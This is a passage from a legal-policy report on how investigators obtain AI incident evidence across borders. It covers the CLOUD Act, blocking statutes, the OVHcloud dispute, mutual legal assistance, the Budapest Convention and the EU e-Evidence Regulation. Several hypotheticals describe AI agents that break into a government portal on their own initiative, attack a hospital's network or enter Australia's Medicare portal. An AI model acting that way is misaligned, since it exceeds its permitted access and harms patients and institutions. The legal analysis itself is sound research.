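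The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018. Congress passed the CLOUD Act the next month, and the government obtained a new warrant under it. In April the Court dismissed the case as moot, four years and four months after the dispute began.

Under the CLOUD Act, a provider of communications or computing services, including a foreign company that operates in the United States, must produce data in its possession, custody or control wherever the data is stored. Fekete and Salloum stress that the Act created no new surveillance powers and that police still need a warrant, based on probable cause, for the contents of messages and files. They add that an American subsidiary may have to produce data held by its foreign parent if a court finds that the subsidiary controls that data.

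The Act also lets providers object to a demand because of foreign law, but few can use this right. A provider has 14 days to object after receiving a demand for contents, and must reasonably believe that the customer is neither an American nor a US resident and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". A government qualifies only if it has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do, and offers providers a similar right to object. The court can cancel or change the demand only if disclosure would actually break that government's law and the change would serve the interests of justice. The judge considers both governments' interests, the likely penalties, the customer's ties to the United States and whether investigators could get the data in time by other means.

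While the court decides, the provider must keep the data but does not have to hand it over, unless the court finds immediate disclosure necessary to prevent harm such as danger to someone's life or the destruction of evidence. Prosecutors would often have a good case for immediate disclosure during an ongoing AI incident.

A provider that fears punishment in China cannot use this procedure, and neither can one that receives a demand for account records alone. Both have to rely on the older case law on comity, which the Act preserved, as Fekete and Salloum note. Raising comity does not automatically pause the demand.

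### Laws that forbid the handover

Several countries have laws that bar companies from directly answering foreign demands for data. The main ones differ in the data they cover and the exceptions they allow.

| Law | Data covered | Main lawful route | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 48 | Personal data | A treaty request, or another GDPR ground for the transfer | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
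| France: blocking statute of 1968 | Information touching on national interests; economic or technical information sought as evidence | A treaty request | Six months in prison and €18,000 for a person; €90,000 for a company |
| China: Data Security Law, Article 36 | Data stored in China | Approval by Chinese authorities | 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) and loss of the business license |
| US: Stored Communications Act | Contents of customers' communications | The customer's consent, a CLOUD Act agreement, or an American warrant obtained through a treaty request | Damages to the people affected |

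Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign order to transfer personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. But the article leaves the GDPR's other grounds for transfer open. One of them allows a transfer to protect someone's vital interests when the person the data describes cannot consent. An operator could use this ground to send an unconscious patient's record to a foreign regulator while doctors there are still receiving wrong doses from the same system. The operator probably could not use it months later to help a prosecutor. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also required cloud providers to protect non-personal data held in the EU from foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law. Such data could include machine logs and model weights.

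The French law is the best-known blocking statute. The French government summarized the law's two parts in March 2026, when it answered Lachaud's parliamentary question *Décision d'un tribunal canadien concernant OVHcloud*. Article 1 forbids giving foreign authorities information that touches on France's security, sovereignty, public order or essential economic interests. Article 1 bis requires foreign requests for evidence to go through treaty channels. It covers technical information and spoken answers, so an engineer may break the law by emailing a log to foreign police or by explaining it to them over the telephone.

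A French company that receives a foreign demand can ask SISSE, an economic security office, for a formal opinion on whether the law applies, and give it to the foreign authority. Prosecutions are rare, but in the best-known case, France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine in 2007 on a lawyer who had sought information for an American lawsuit.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law bars organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval. It sets no deadline for approval and leaves unclear whether a foreign AI safety regulator counts as a law enforcement body. The ban may not cover an engineer in California who can open the logs remotely, but Chinese police could still act against the operator's staff in China.

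The United States has a blocking rule of its own in the Stored Communications Act, which forbids providers that serve the public to disclose the contents of customers' communications except in listed cases. One exception lets a provider give contents to a "governmental entity" at once if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The Act defines that term as a federal, state or local body in the United States. So an American operator that finds a dangerous plan in a user's conversations can send them to the FBI, but it cannot use this exception to send them to the Japanese police, even if the likely victims are in Japan. But American law generally lets a provider give account records to a foreign government voluntarily.

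### The OVHcloud case

OVHcloud, a French cloud company, has more than 46 data centers, two of them in Canada. Canadian police demanded to know from it who was behind four internet addresses. Its dispute with them concerns ordinary cloud customers, but any investigator of an AI incident might make the same kind of demand.

On 19 April 2024 the Ontario Court of Justice ordered the French parent company and its Canadian subsidiary to produce subscriber and account data linked to the addresses, but not the contents of any messages. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police wanted the data for a national security investigation. The servers were in France, the United Kingdom and Australia. According to court documents described in heise online's *Canadian Court*, the subsidiary had no technical access to the parent's data in Europe.

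SISSE warned in May 2024, and in more detail in January 2025, that giving the data directly to the police would be illegal. In February 2025 the French justice ministry offered to speed up a treaty request. OVHcloud had already secured the data, so waiting did not risk losing it. The police and prosecutors still insisted on direct disclosure.

A company can challenge a Canadian production order in two ways, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. It can ask a judge to revoke or change the order because producing the data would be unreasonable or because the law protects the data from disclosure. If the company gives notice within 30 days of the order, it does not have to produce the data until the judge decides. It can also ask a higher court to review the order, but this does not automatically suspend the duty to produce the data, so the company has to ask for a stay as well.

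OVHcloud lost the first challenge on 25 September 2025. Justice Heather Perkins-McVey held that the Canadian subsidiary had enough control over the data, partly because it had earlier helped police with an address hosted in Germany. The judge found jurisdiction over the French parent through its "virtual presence", because the group operated data centers in Canada and its website presented it as one global business. The judge accepted that the French statute applied but saw no real risk of prosecution. The judge also considered a treaty request optional and potentially slow, and held that national security outweighed comity. Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty* quotes the judge as saying that the court must balance "the interests of the state and the respondent", which leaves out the interests of France.

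The idea of virtual presence comes from a 2018 British Columbia case about Craigslist, an American classified ads website. The appeal court accepted that a production order could be made only against a person in Canada, but thought it artificial to distinguish physical from virtual presence in the internet era. Other courts followed. According to McCarthy Tétrault, the trial judge in an Alberta case about Facebook treated the company's virtual presence as common knowledge that needed no proof. McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police* describes a ruling that upheld an order for data stored and accessible only in California. Canada's Attorney General has since relied on the Craigslist and Facebook rulings, and on an Ontario decision against another American company, textPlus, before the Federal Court.

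David Fraser, a Canadian lawyer who advises companies on police demands for data, argues in *What digital sovereignty?* (2025) that these cases do not support the order against OVHcloud. His argument therefore comes from the companies' side. Craigslist had promised to answer an order if the police obtained one, and Facebook had answered, whereas OVHcloud's parent rejected Canadian jurisdiction from the start. Courts also usually heard only the prosecution in such cases. The judge cited another precedent, about Toronto-Dominion Bank, but it concerned a parent's control over its subsidiary, the reverse of the question about OVHcloud's Canadian company.

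Fraser also objects to treating past help as proof of control. The subsidiary had handed over the German data because its foreign affiliate agreed and no law prohibited it. Fraser warns that if courts hold such cooperation against a company, its lawyers will advise it to refuse future requests. On the French statute, Fraser argues that a law binds a company even if prosecutors rarely enforce it, and that Canada can hardly complain if foreign courts order Canadian companies to break Canadian law.

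The prosecution's answer was that OVHcloud chose to do business in Canada and presented itself there as a single enterprise, that its subsidiary had produced foreign data before, and that the French penalty was mostly theoretical. Its argument about corporate structure has some force for AI incidents. If the formal division between companies always decided the matter, an operator could place all its logs in an affiliate that no investigating state could reach. Fraser is more persuasive on the facts. France had offered the data, and OVHcloud later said that French authorities would process a request "within a matter of weeks". Had Canada sent one in February 2025 and France taken three months, the police would have had the data that France could supply four months before the ruling. (Records held only in Britain or Australia might have needed separate requests.)

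Canada had itself taken a stricter view of territory. A dispute over Google's search results reached its Supreme Court in 2017. Woods records that the Attorney General in that case called applying Canadian law in another state without consent an impermissible use of enforcement jurisdiction, a state's power to compel obedience. Fraser makes essentially the same point about an order to a company with no physical presence in Canada, reasoning that an order differs from a request because it carries the threat of prosecution.

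The judge gave the companies until 27 October 2025 to produce the data. They asked the Ontario Superior Court to review the ruling and suspend the order, arguing that they would otherwise have to choose which country's criminal law to break. The outcome of the review does not appear to be public, but on 31 July 2026 OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice. OVHcloud said it would contest the charges.

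Failing to comply with the Canadian order without a lawful excuse carries a fine of up to 250,000 Canadian dollars, six months in prison, or both. Obstruction can bring a person up to ten years in prison, and a company's fine has no fixed limit if prosecutors proceed by indictment. The maximum French fine for a company is €90,000. A company that compared only the penalties would obey Canada, which suggests that the French statute is too weak to protect the data by itself.

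OVHcloud faced a true conflict of laws, which it could only ask the two governments to resolve. Canada could have done so by sending a treaty request, or France by permitting disclosure.

A provision in Canada's Bill C-22 would let courts authorize police to request subscriber and transmission data directly from foreign platforms (Geist, 2026). Michael Geist, a law professor, expects it to weaken privacy safeguards. It would not override a foreign law that forbids a platform to answer. The EU is approaching the matter through trade. *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* (Geist, 2026) describes conditions for Canadian cloud companies that want sensitive European government contracts. One would bar Canadian police and security agencies from using any power over cloud providers that conflicts with European rules on government access to data.

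### How courts weigh a foreign prohibition

The leading American case began with the crash of a French-built aircraft in Iowa in 1980. The injured sued the manufacturers, including Aérospatiale, and requested documents held in France. The companies cited the French blocking statute and argued that the request had to go through an international convention on evidence. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that the convention was optional and that a blocking statute does not remove an American court's power to order production. It told courts to weigh five factors for each request: the importance of the documents, how specific the request is, whether the information originated in the United States, whether there are other ways to get it, and the interests of the two countries. Many lower courts also consider the hardship to the company and whether it has acted in good faith.

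Canadian courts are not bound by this test, but it helps to show what was unusual about OVHcloud.

| Factor | Facts in the OVHcloud case | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Could identify the customers behind addresses in a national security case | Produce |
| Specificity | Four addresses | Produce |
| Origin of the information | Outside Canada | Withhold |
| Other means | France offered a fast treaty route | Withhold |
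| Interests of the two states | Canada's security against France's control over evidence gathering | Disputed |
| Hardship | Criminal liability in France, but few prosecutions | Disputed |
| Good faith | Data secured, official French opinions obtained | Withhold, or reduce the penalty |

The availability of other ways to get the data is the clearest factor here, and it should have counted for more than it did. American courts decided this factor differently in a case about three Chinese banks. In December 2017 investigators demanded the banks' records on a company suspected of helping North Korea evade sanctions. China wanted the request to go through its treaty with the United States, but the courts found that China had a poor record of answering such requests. They fined each bank $50,000 a day, and an appeals court upheld the penalties in July 2019.

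A company's good faith matters mostly after a court has ordered it to produce data. In a 1958 case, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order for a Swiss holding company to produce records that Swiss law protected, but ruled that the company's lawsuit should not be dismissed over the missing records, because it had tried in good faith to comply. The American *Restatement (Fourth)* describes a similar defense of foreign compulsion, which allows a court to excuse a violation or reduce the penalty if the company was likely to face severe sanctions abroad and had tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. The defense is discretionary, and a foreign law that prosecutors rarely enforce may not threaten sanctions severe enough to support it.

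Courts sometimes defer to foreign law completely. In 2005, American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices. The makers argued that Chinese law had required them to coordinate, and in 2021 a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed on grounds of comity.

Woods defends this kind of weighing and wants judges to identify and compare the governments' interests, then defer where the foreign interest is stronger. Almost any national rule about the internet has effects abroad, so courts cannot avoid conflicts by staying within their territory. No doctrine of deference forbids a production order merely because the data is overseas. If governments find no legitimate way to assert their interests, Woods expects them to take physical control of local networks, which would harm business, privacy and free speech.

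The obvious objection is that the judge works for one of the two governments. Perkins-McVey could examine a Canadian investigation closely, while officials described France's interest in letters. Woods discusses other scholars who doubt that courts should make policy on fast-changing technology, and there is a similar debate about the role of courts in foreign affairs. Woods answers that courts have long handled cross-border disputes with these tools. This answer is fair but incomplete, because the outcome remains hard to predict, which is a serious defect for a company that must decide before any judge has ruled.

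If a foreign prohibition could always defeat an order, governments would write broader prohibitions, some of them to hide their own misconduct. But governments would have little reason to offer the kind of cooperation France offered if courts never deferred. The best rule may be to give a prohibition more weight the faster and more reliable the official route for obtaining the data is. In an emergency this would usually favor disclosure, because even a few weeks is too long to wait when an AI agent is still doing damage.

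### What an operator can do within hours

OVHcloud waited 17 months for its first ruling, and the Chinese banks' case took about 19 months from the demands to the appeal decision. Judges can rule on an urgent request for a stay within days or even hours, but they decide only whether to pause the order. An operator with a six-hour deadline must therefore act on its own reading of the law.

A company that receives such an order first needs to find out where copies of the data are. If a copy is already in the country that issued the order, the conflict may disappear. For example, Article 36 of China's Data Security Law applies to data stored in China. But the GDPR can still apply to personal data after it has left Europe. Copying files out of the restrictive country after an order arrives is riskier, because the export may itself be illegal.

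The operator should then separate what it can lawfully give from what it cannot. Suppose Canadian investigators want the full log, stored in France, of an agent that is attacking a hospital. The operator could immediately explain how to recognize the agent's traffic, which passwords to change and how to cut off its access. The French rule on evidence covers information meant for foreign proceedings, so a warning meant to stop an attack has a better chance of being lawful than a file for a prosecutor. The operator should state that purpose in writing, although the police might still use the warning as evidence.

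For the rest, the operator can secure the data, name the law that forbids disclosure, and ask the investigators to extend the deadline or send a treaty request. At the same time, it can ask the foreign authority for permission. SISSE's first letter in the OVHcloud case came the month after the order, so permission within hours is unlikely unless the two governments already have an arrangement. The operator can also apply to the court for a stay. A record of these steps will help it show good faith later.

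If these steps don't resolve the conflict, the operator has to choose which law to break. Because a company can still hand data over later but cannot undo a disclosure, it has a reason to withhold the data until a judge has considered the foreign law. That reason loses its force when delay would endanger people. The CLOUD Act makes a similar distinction by letting a court order immediate disclosure while an objection is pending.

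### Agent logs, customer accounts and model weights

The legal obstacles depend on what the investigators want.

| Data | Main obstacle | Often the quickest lawful source |
|---|---|---|
| Log of an operator's internal agent | Personal data or secrets that the agent collected; local blocking statutes | The operator, after removing protected material |
| Log of a customer's agent | US ban on giving contents to foreign governments | The customer |
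| Customer account details | GDPR and blocking statutes | The operator, if local law allows; otherwise a treaty request |
| Model weights | Export controls, trade secrets and the risk of theft | Supervised testing of the model in place of a copy |

The Stored Communications Act was written for services that carry or store other people's material. An internal agent, such as the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal, has no customer, and its log is the company's own business record. The Act's ban on disclosing contents would therefore probably not have stopped OpenAI from giving Australia that log. For the same reason, American prosecutors would probably need only an ordinary subpoena to get it, not a CLOUD Act warrant.

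A customer's agent is different, because its log contains the customer's instructions and the system's replies. A public AI service probably counts as a provider under the Act, since it stores and processes material for its users, although Congress chose the Act's terms in 1986, before such services existed. But the ban on disclosure doesn't bind the customer. A Japanese hospital that received a dangerous dose recommendation can give Japanese investigators its own copy of the exchange, or consent to the operator doing so. The operator can help by making such logs easy for customers to download, but relying on the customer's cooperation fails when the customer is the suspect.

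Technical details such as the time of a request, the region that ran it and the tools the agent used may count as records about the customer rather than contents. An American operator could then give them to a foreign government voluntarily, subject to other countries' laws. Records and contents are easier to separate in an emergency if the operator already stores them in different files. Account details raise the same problem as in the OVHcloud case, and investigators looking for the person behind an agent may have only four addresses on foreign servers to start from.

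The CLOUD Act's rule on foreign data does not obviously cover model weights, because they are neither a customer's communications nor records about a customer. A subpoena might cover them, and an operator that keeps copies in many countries would struggle to deny that it controls them. The state may also find a copy in a data center on its own territory, where its police can seize the disks without an order that applies abroad. If the operator has encrypted the files and keeps the keys elsewhere, the dispute will be about whether the state can obtain the keys.

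Handing over weights is riskier than handing over a log, because the recipient could run the model without the operator's safeguards and a leak cannot be undone. The operator's home state may also forbid the transfer under export controls, which were the legal basis for the American order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models. Investigators seldom need a copy of the weights to learn what a system did, because they can read the logs and test the same version of the model on the operator's machines with their own expert present. They would have a stronger claim to a copy if they had reason to think the operator had tampered with the test version, or if nobody else could examine the model independently.

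## Mutual legal assistance and faster channels for evidence

When a foreign law blocks a production order, investigators can turn to mutual legal assistance, the formal process by which one state asks another to obtain evidence for a criminal case. The second state uses its own courts, so the company receives a domestic order that it can lawfully obey. France offered Canada this route in the OVHcloud dispute. The main drawback of mutual legal assistance is that it is slow.

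### One request from Spain to California and back

Suppose a customer's AI agent breaks into a private Spanish hospital's network, and the agent's American operator stores the customer's conversations with it on servers in California. American law forbids the operator to give those conversations directly to the Spanish police, so the police have to make a formal request.

The investigator first works out which company holds the data. A Spanish judge or prosecutor then writes a request describing the suspected crime, the account and the evidence the account should contain, and a translator puts the request into English. Spain's central authority, the office in its justice ministry that sends and receives such requests, checks the papers and forwards them to its US counterpart in the Department of Justice. A lawyer there reviews the facts. US law requires a warrant for the contents of conversations,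 so the request must show probable cause to believe that the account holds evidence of a crime. Spanish law does not use that test, and if the request falls short, the lawyer sends questions back through the Spanish ministry. Once the answers are good enough, a federal prosecutor asks a judge for the warrant and serves it on the operator. The operator extracts the conversations, and American officials remove anything the warrant does not cover and send the rest back through both central authorities.

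The operator's search may take only hours. Most of the delay probably comes from queues at the central authorities and letters about incomplete requests. *The U.K.-U.S. Data Access Agreement* (Deedman and Propp, 2025) says the Justice Department struggled to keep up as requests multiplied, and that answers often took many months. A 2013 US government review put the usual time at about 10 months, with some requests taking much longer, according to CSIS's *The CLOUD Act and Transatlantic Trust*. The European Commission also gives an average of 10 months in explaining the EU's new rules on evidence.

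The American measurement is 13 years old, and neither figure shows how long each stage takes. The best recent evidence is a survey in the *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), published by Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and for prosecutors. Judges and prosecutors in the EU named their three main problems with requests to non-EU countries in 2024. The most common was the length of the procedure, named by 73 percent. Another 38 percent named the lack of timely answers in urgent cases, and 33 percent said that companies kept data too briefly or not at all, so even a request that a court grants can yield no evidence.

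EU countries usually request evidence from each other through a European Investigation Order, which allows up to 120 days. Even there, a quarter of respondents complained of missed deadlines.

### Voluntary disclosure in an emergency

Police can ask the company directly, without going through either government. American providers can usually disclose account and connection records voluntarily, and large companies have online portals and specialized staff for urgent requests. In the sample that Europol and Eurojust studied, EU authorities made 28,608 emergency requests in 2024, 32 percent more than the year before.

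The company decides whether the danger is real and how much data to hand over. It must also check who sent the request, since criminals have obtained people's data by sending fake emergency requests from hacked police accounts. A company that receives its first such request during an AI incident may respond too slowly or fail to spot a fake. Google and Meta received 82 percent of the requests in the sample, so the figures are weak evidence of how AI companies would respond.

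The emergency exception in American law allows operators to disclose the contents of conversations only to domestic authorities, so Spanish police would have to ask the FBI to obtain the conversations and pass them on. This can take hours instead of months, but both the operator and the FBI have to agree.

Police may also be unable to use the data they receive. Authorities in only 14 of the 27 EU countries said their law allows them to obtain data this way, and 12 of those countries accept it as evidence in court. Admissibility hardly matters when police are using the data to stop an ongoing attack.

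### The Budapest Convention and its new protocol

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime, is open to countries outside Europe. Papua New Guinea became its 82nd party in 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). The United States, Japan and Australia are also parties, but China and Russia are not.

Each party to the Convention must run a contact point that other parties can reach at any hour. Through this 24/7 network, an investigator can ask another country to have a company preserve data at once. The company must then keep the data for at least 60 days. If a formal request for assistance arrives in that time, it must keep the data until the requested country decides on the request. The network can protect evidence within hours, but the investigator usually still needs mutual legal assistance to read it. The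 Convention covers electronic evidence of any crime, including crimes that don't involve hacking.

The Convention's Second Additional Protocol would speed up disclosure by letting an authority in one country order a provider in another to disclose subscriber information, such as a customer's name and address. In an emergency, meaning a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety, it would also let the contact points arrange disclosure of any stored data, including contents, without a formal request for assistance.

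Countries can attach conditions when they join the Protocol. Verdragenbank's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists declarations by Hungary and Costa Rica asking that their prosecutors be notified whenever a foreign authority sends an order to a provider on their territory. Costa Rica may also require the provider to consult prosecutors before answering. These checks protect customers but add a step. Europol and Eurojust note that the Protocol lacks the binding deadlines and strong enforcement of the EU's new rules.

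The Protocol is not in force. It requires five ratifications and takes effect at least three months after the fifth. Serbia and Japan ratified it in 2023, Hungary in February 2026, and Costa Rica in April, according to the Council of Europe's *Costa Rica becomes the fourth state to ratify the Second Additional Protocol* (2026). It still had four ratifications in September, so it cannot take effect before January 2027. The president of Eurojust had expected it to take effect in August 2026.

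### The UN cybercrime convention

Countries began signing a United Nations cybercrime treaty in Hanoi in October 2025. It provides for another round-the-clock network and for sharing electronic evidence of serious crimes, meaning those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. It could eventually connect countries that have stayed out of the Budapest Convention. Russia proposed the treaty and planned to start ratifying it, with reservations, by the end of 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

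The UN Cybercrime Convention is not in force. It needs 40 ratifications, and Vietnam's, in April 2026, was only the second, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam ratifies UN Cybercrime Convention, first in Southeast Asia*. Governments are still arguing over the role of civil society groups in the meetings that will oversee the treaty, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol to the treaty. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees this as an opening for Russia's efforts to control information. An operator should not plan on using the treaty in an incident any time soon.

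### American agreements with Britain and Australia

The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets the United States make agreements under which foreign authorities can send their orders directly to American providers. Such an agreement lifts the American ban on providers giving those authorities the contents of communications. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in 2022 and the one with Australia in 2024.

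An order under these agreements must concern serious crime, but it can be used to prevent or detect crime as well as to prosecute it. A judge or another independent authority must be able to review the order. Britain and Australia may not target Americans or anyone in the United States, and the United States accepts similar limits in return. The United States also may not use evidence from the other country in a death penalty case without that country's permission. The agreements set no common response time, but a British overseas production order, which is used to obtain evidence for trial, normally gives the provider seven days to comply.

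Britain made 20,104 requests in the first two years of its agreement with the United States, up to October 2024, or about 27 a day. Deedman and Propp report that less than 1 percent were for evidence to use at trial. Most requests relied on interception warrants, which can also cover stored messages, but British prosecutors can seldom use the results in court. The agreement has therefore mostly helped British authorities find suspects and prevent crimes, which is closer to incident response than gathering evidence for trial is. These figures cover only Britain's requests. Australia's agreement was less than a year old when the count ended, and the United States has used the British agreement far less than Britain has.

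The agreements remove a legal obstacle but do not themselves force a provider to answer. Some British companies have been reluctant to comply with American requests because they worry about British data protection law, and companies in both countries have asked for more information than a domestic order would contain. The British agreement also faces political trouble. In June 2025 members of Congress from both parties objected to a reported British order that would require Apple to be able to decrypt its customers' data.

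The bar on targeting Americans is a serious limit in AI incidents because the CLOUD Act counts a company incorporated in the United States as an American. Australia therefore could not have used its agreement to investigate OpenAI itself over the Medicare portal. The agreement would have been more useful if a customer in a third country had sent the agent.

### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

The EU has had the most detailed of the faster channels since 18 August 2026. Its e-Evidence Regulation lets an authority in one EU country send an order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another, wherever the data is stored. Denmark does not take part. The text, which appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225*, creates the European Production Order, which requires a provider to hand over data, and the European Preservation Order, which requires a provider to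 keep it.

The rules depend on how sensitive the data is. For any criminal offense, a prosecutor or judge can order a provider to produce subscriber details or IP addresses needed only to identify a user. Only a judge or court can approve an order for content or for other traffic data, such as who contacted whom and when. For these orders, the offense must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or appear on a list that includes terrorism and attacks on computer systems. Every production order must be necessary and proportionate, and the authority must be able to issue a similar order in a domestic case.

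For contents and most traffic data, the authority must also notify the country where the provider's representative is, unless the offense and the person concerned are both in the authority's own country. The notified country can refuse on limited grounds, such as press freedom, legal privilege or a manifest breach of fundamental rights.

| Step | Ordinary case | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Provider hands over data, no notification needed | Within 10 days | Within 8 hours |
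| Provider hands over data, notification needed | After 10 days, or sooner if the notified country clears the order | Within 8 hours, without waiting for the notified country |
| Notified country may refuse | Within 10 days | Within 96 hours; the authority must then delete data it already has or restrict its use |
| Provider preserves data | Without undue delay, for 60 days, plus 30 if needed | The same |

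An emergency means an imminent threat to someone's life, physical integrity or safety. A threat to critical infrastructure counts only if its failure would create such a danger, such as by cutting off basic supplies. An AI agent disrupting a hospital's drug deliveries would probably meet this test, while one copying a bank's files would not. In an emergency, an investigating authority can also order the disclosure of subscriber details or the preservation of data before a judge or prosecutor approves the order, if its national law allows this in domestic cases, but it must seek approval within 48 hours.

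Member states must be able to fine a provider up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover. To have a fine imposed, the authority that issued the order has to ask the country where the provider's representative is, which then has up to five working days to decide whether to recognize the order. The eight-hour deadline therefore works only if the provider cooperates willingly.

The Regulation may not cover every AI operator. It applies to communications services, internet domain services, and services that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of the service. A cloud company clearly qualifies. A chatbot that keeps a history of conversations might, but a medical tool that discards each question after answering it probably does not. Investigators can go directly to the cloud company that hosts an operator's data if they cannot identify the operator or if contacting it might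 harm the investigation. The Regulation covers only data about services offered in the EU, which seems to leave out the log of an operator's internal agent. If a provider stores data for a public authority, only that authority's country can order the provider to hand it over, so a German prosecutor could not use this channel for records that a cloud company keeps for a public hospital in Spain.

Many national governments were late in passing the laws required by a companion directive, under which providers appoint someone to receive the orders. On 27 March 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against 22 countries that had not fully complied, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026). Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, passed its law on 15 July. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The EU's e-Evidence Package Takes Effect Today* found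 that fewer than half of the member states had the necessary laws on 18 August. The computer system for exchanging orders was not fully working either, so the Commission suggested secure email and providers' own portals as substitutes.

These delays do not excuse providers. Authorities had begun to send orders by late September, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026). But many police officers may not yet know how to use the new rules. In the survey by Europol and Eurojust, 40 percent of law enforcement respondents were not at all familiar with them and 8 percent were very familiar. Eurojust has set up a help desk that can assist with drafting and coordinate requests from different countries.

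### When American law forbids what the EU orders

In the Spanish hospital case, a judge in Madrid could now send a production order to the operator's representative in Ireland, assuming that the Regulation covers the operator. If lives were at risk, the operator would have eight hours to hand over the customer's conversations. The Stored Communications Act would still forbid it to give them to a foreign government. The operator would face a true conflict unless the customer consented or another exception applied. (The conflict may be weaker if an Irish subsidiary holds the data, since it is unclear how far the American ban reaches abroad.)

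In this situation, Article 17 of the Regulation requires the operator to tell the Spanish and Irish authorities why it is not complying. The operator has 10 days from receiving the order to file a reasoned objection that explains the foreign law and why it applies. The objection cannot be based only on the data being outside the EU or on American law having no similar kind of order.

The Spanish authority then reviews its order. If it wants to maintain the order, it must ask a Spanish court to decide, and the operator does not have to produce the data in the meantime. The court first determines whether American law applies and forbids this disclosure. If so, it weighs the two sides and must give particular weight to the interest that the American law protects and to each country's connection with the case, such as where the victims are. It also considers the provider's links to the United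 States, the seriousness of the crime, the need for speed and the penalties the provider could face. The court can ask American authorities for information, and must in particular do so if fundamental rights or national security are at stake. It can then uphold or cancel the order.

Article 17 sets no deadline for the court's decision. In an emergency, the operator apparently has to announce the problem within eight hours but can still take the full 10 days to file its objection. The emergency exception to notification prevents a second EU country from delaying the handover, but there is no equivalent exception for a conflict with American law. A court could hear the case urgently under national procedure, but the Regulation does not require it to.

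Upholding the order would not lift the American ban either. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), a paper from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, draws on private discussions with officials, academics and companies. Most participants who discussed the Regulation thought Article 17 offered weak protection because it relies on broad judicial discretion and no court has yet applied it. They pointed out that the CLOUD Act's balancing test has the same weakness.

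A preservation order raises fewer legal problems. In *EU e-Evidence*, Judge-Raza (2026) advises American providers to check every production order against American law, but notes that preservation does not itself require disclosure. The Spanish authorities could therefore have the conversations preserved immediately and send a mutual legal assistance request within the 60 days. Once they confirmed sending it, the operator would have to keep the data for as long as the request took. The evidence would be secure, but the authorities might not be able to read it for 10 months. For information they needed the same day, they would have to rely on the FBI and the operator's voluntary help.

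An agreement between the EU and the United States could remove the conflict by lifting the American ban for orders that met agreed conditions. It would also give American orders a treaty basis under Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's own limit on foreign demands. The two sides opened talks in 2019, stopped while the EU finished its Regulation, and resumed in 2023. According to DFRLab, the talks were well advanced before the US administration changed in 2025 but had frozen by mid-2026. Participants blamed a wider loss of trust, mainly over American demands to acquire or control Greenland. Disputes over European regulation of technology companies further damaged trust. A meeting of EU and US justice and interior ministers planned for late June disappeared from the public calendar without explanation.

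Microsoft supported the paper and took part in the discussions, and it would benefit from an agreement that spared it such conflicts. The account of the freeze is still plausible, because the paper cites separate research from June that found that the talks had stalled. Participants thought a lack of American interest was the bigger obstacle.

An EU–US agreement would face obstacles even if relations improved. In *Navigating Toward an EU-U.S. Agreement on Electronic Evidence*, Propp (2023) asks whether the EU counts as a "foreign government" under the CLOUD Act. The United States would also have to judge whether every member state respects the rule of law, and Hungary would be an obvious difficulty. American investigators would gain less from the agreement if it barred them from targeting anyone in the EU, as the British agreement does for people in Britain. An earlier EU–US treaty on legal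 assistance took five extra years to come into force because the United States wanted separate documents with each member state.

Propp also describes a possible compromise. Germany and the United States have agreed to try a treaty request first and to use unilateral orders only if the answer takes too long. A similar rule for AI incidents would need a time limit of hours or a few days to be of much use.

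### Incidents without a suspect or a clear offense

Apart from voluntary disclosure, all of these channels depend on a crime, and an AI agent can do serious damage without anyone having committed one. The Budapest Convention requires its parties to punish intentional access to a computer without permission. If an engineer tells an agent to research medical spending and the agent breaks into a government portal on its own initiative, it is hard to say who intended the break-in, and a court cannot convict the agent because it is not a person.

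This may matter little at the start of an incident. Police often investigate before they have a suspect, and they cannot know at first whether a human directed the agent. The e-Evidence Regulation allows orders to identify an unknown user, and it covers offenses for which a company can be liable. Prosecutors may also be able to charge a crime that does not require intent. In Germany, for example, negligently causing a death carries up to five years in prison, which is enough to allow a production order for content data. If an AI system's wrong dose recommendation killed a patient there, investigators could probably use the Regulation to order evidence from a provider it covers. The notified country might still refuse if its own law did not treat the conduct as a crime.

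The gap is widest when an incident harms nobody or first appears to be an accident. Investigators need reason to suspect a crime before they can order anyone to produce the agent's log, but the log may be the only way to learn whether someone gave the agent a criminal instruction. If the log shows a technical fault, investigators lose the basis for further orders just when engineers most need to know whether the fault could recur elsewhere. Prosecutors could keep a weak case open to collect more data, but this would stretch powers that legislators limited to crime and could make companies less willing to volunteer information.

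### What safety regulators can use

Even if no one is to blame, a safety regulator wants to know what failed and whether it could happen again. Its access to mutual legal assistance and the faster channels for evidence varies.

| Channel | Can a safety regulator use it? |
|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Sometimes; the EU–US treaty covers regulators that expect a prosecution or a referral to prosecutors |
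| Budapest 24/7 network | Only through the police or prosecutors, for a criminal case |
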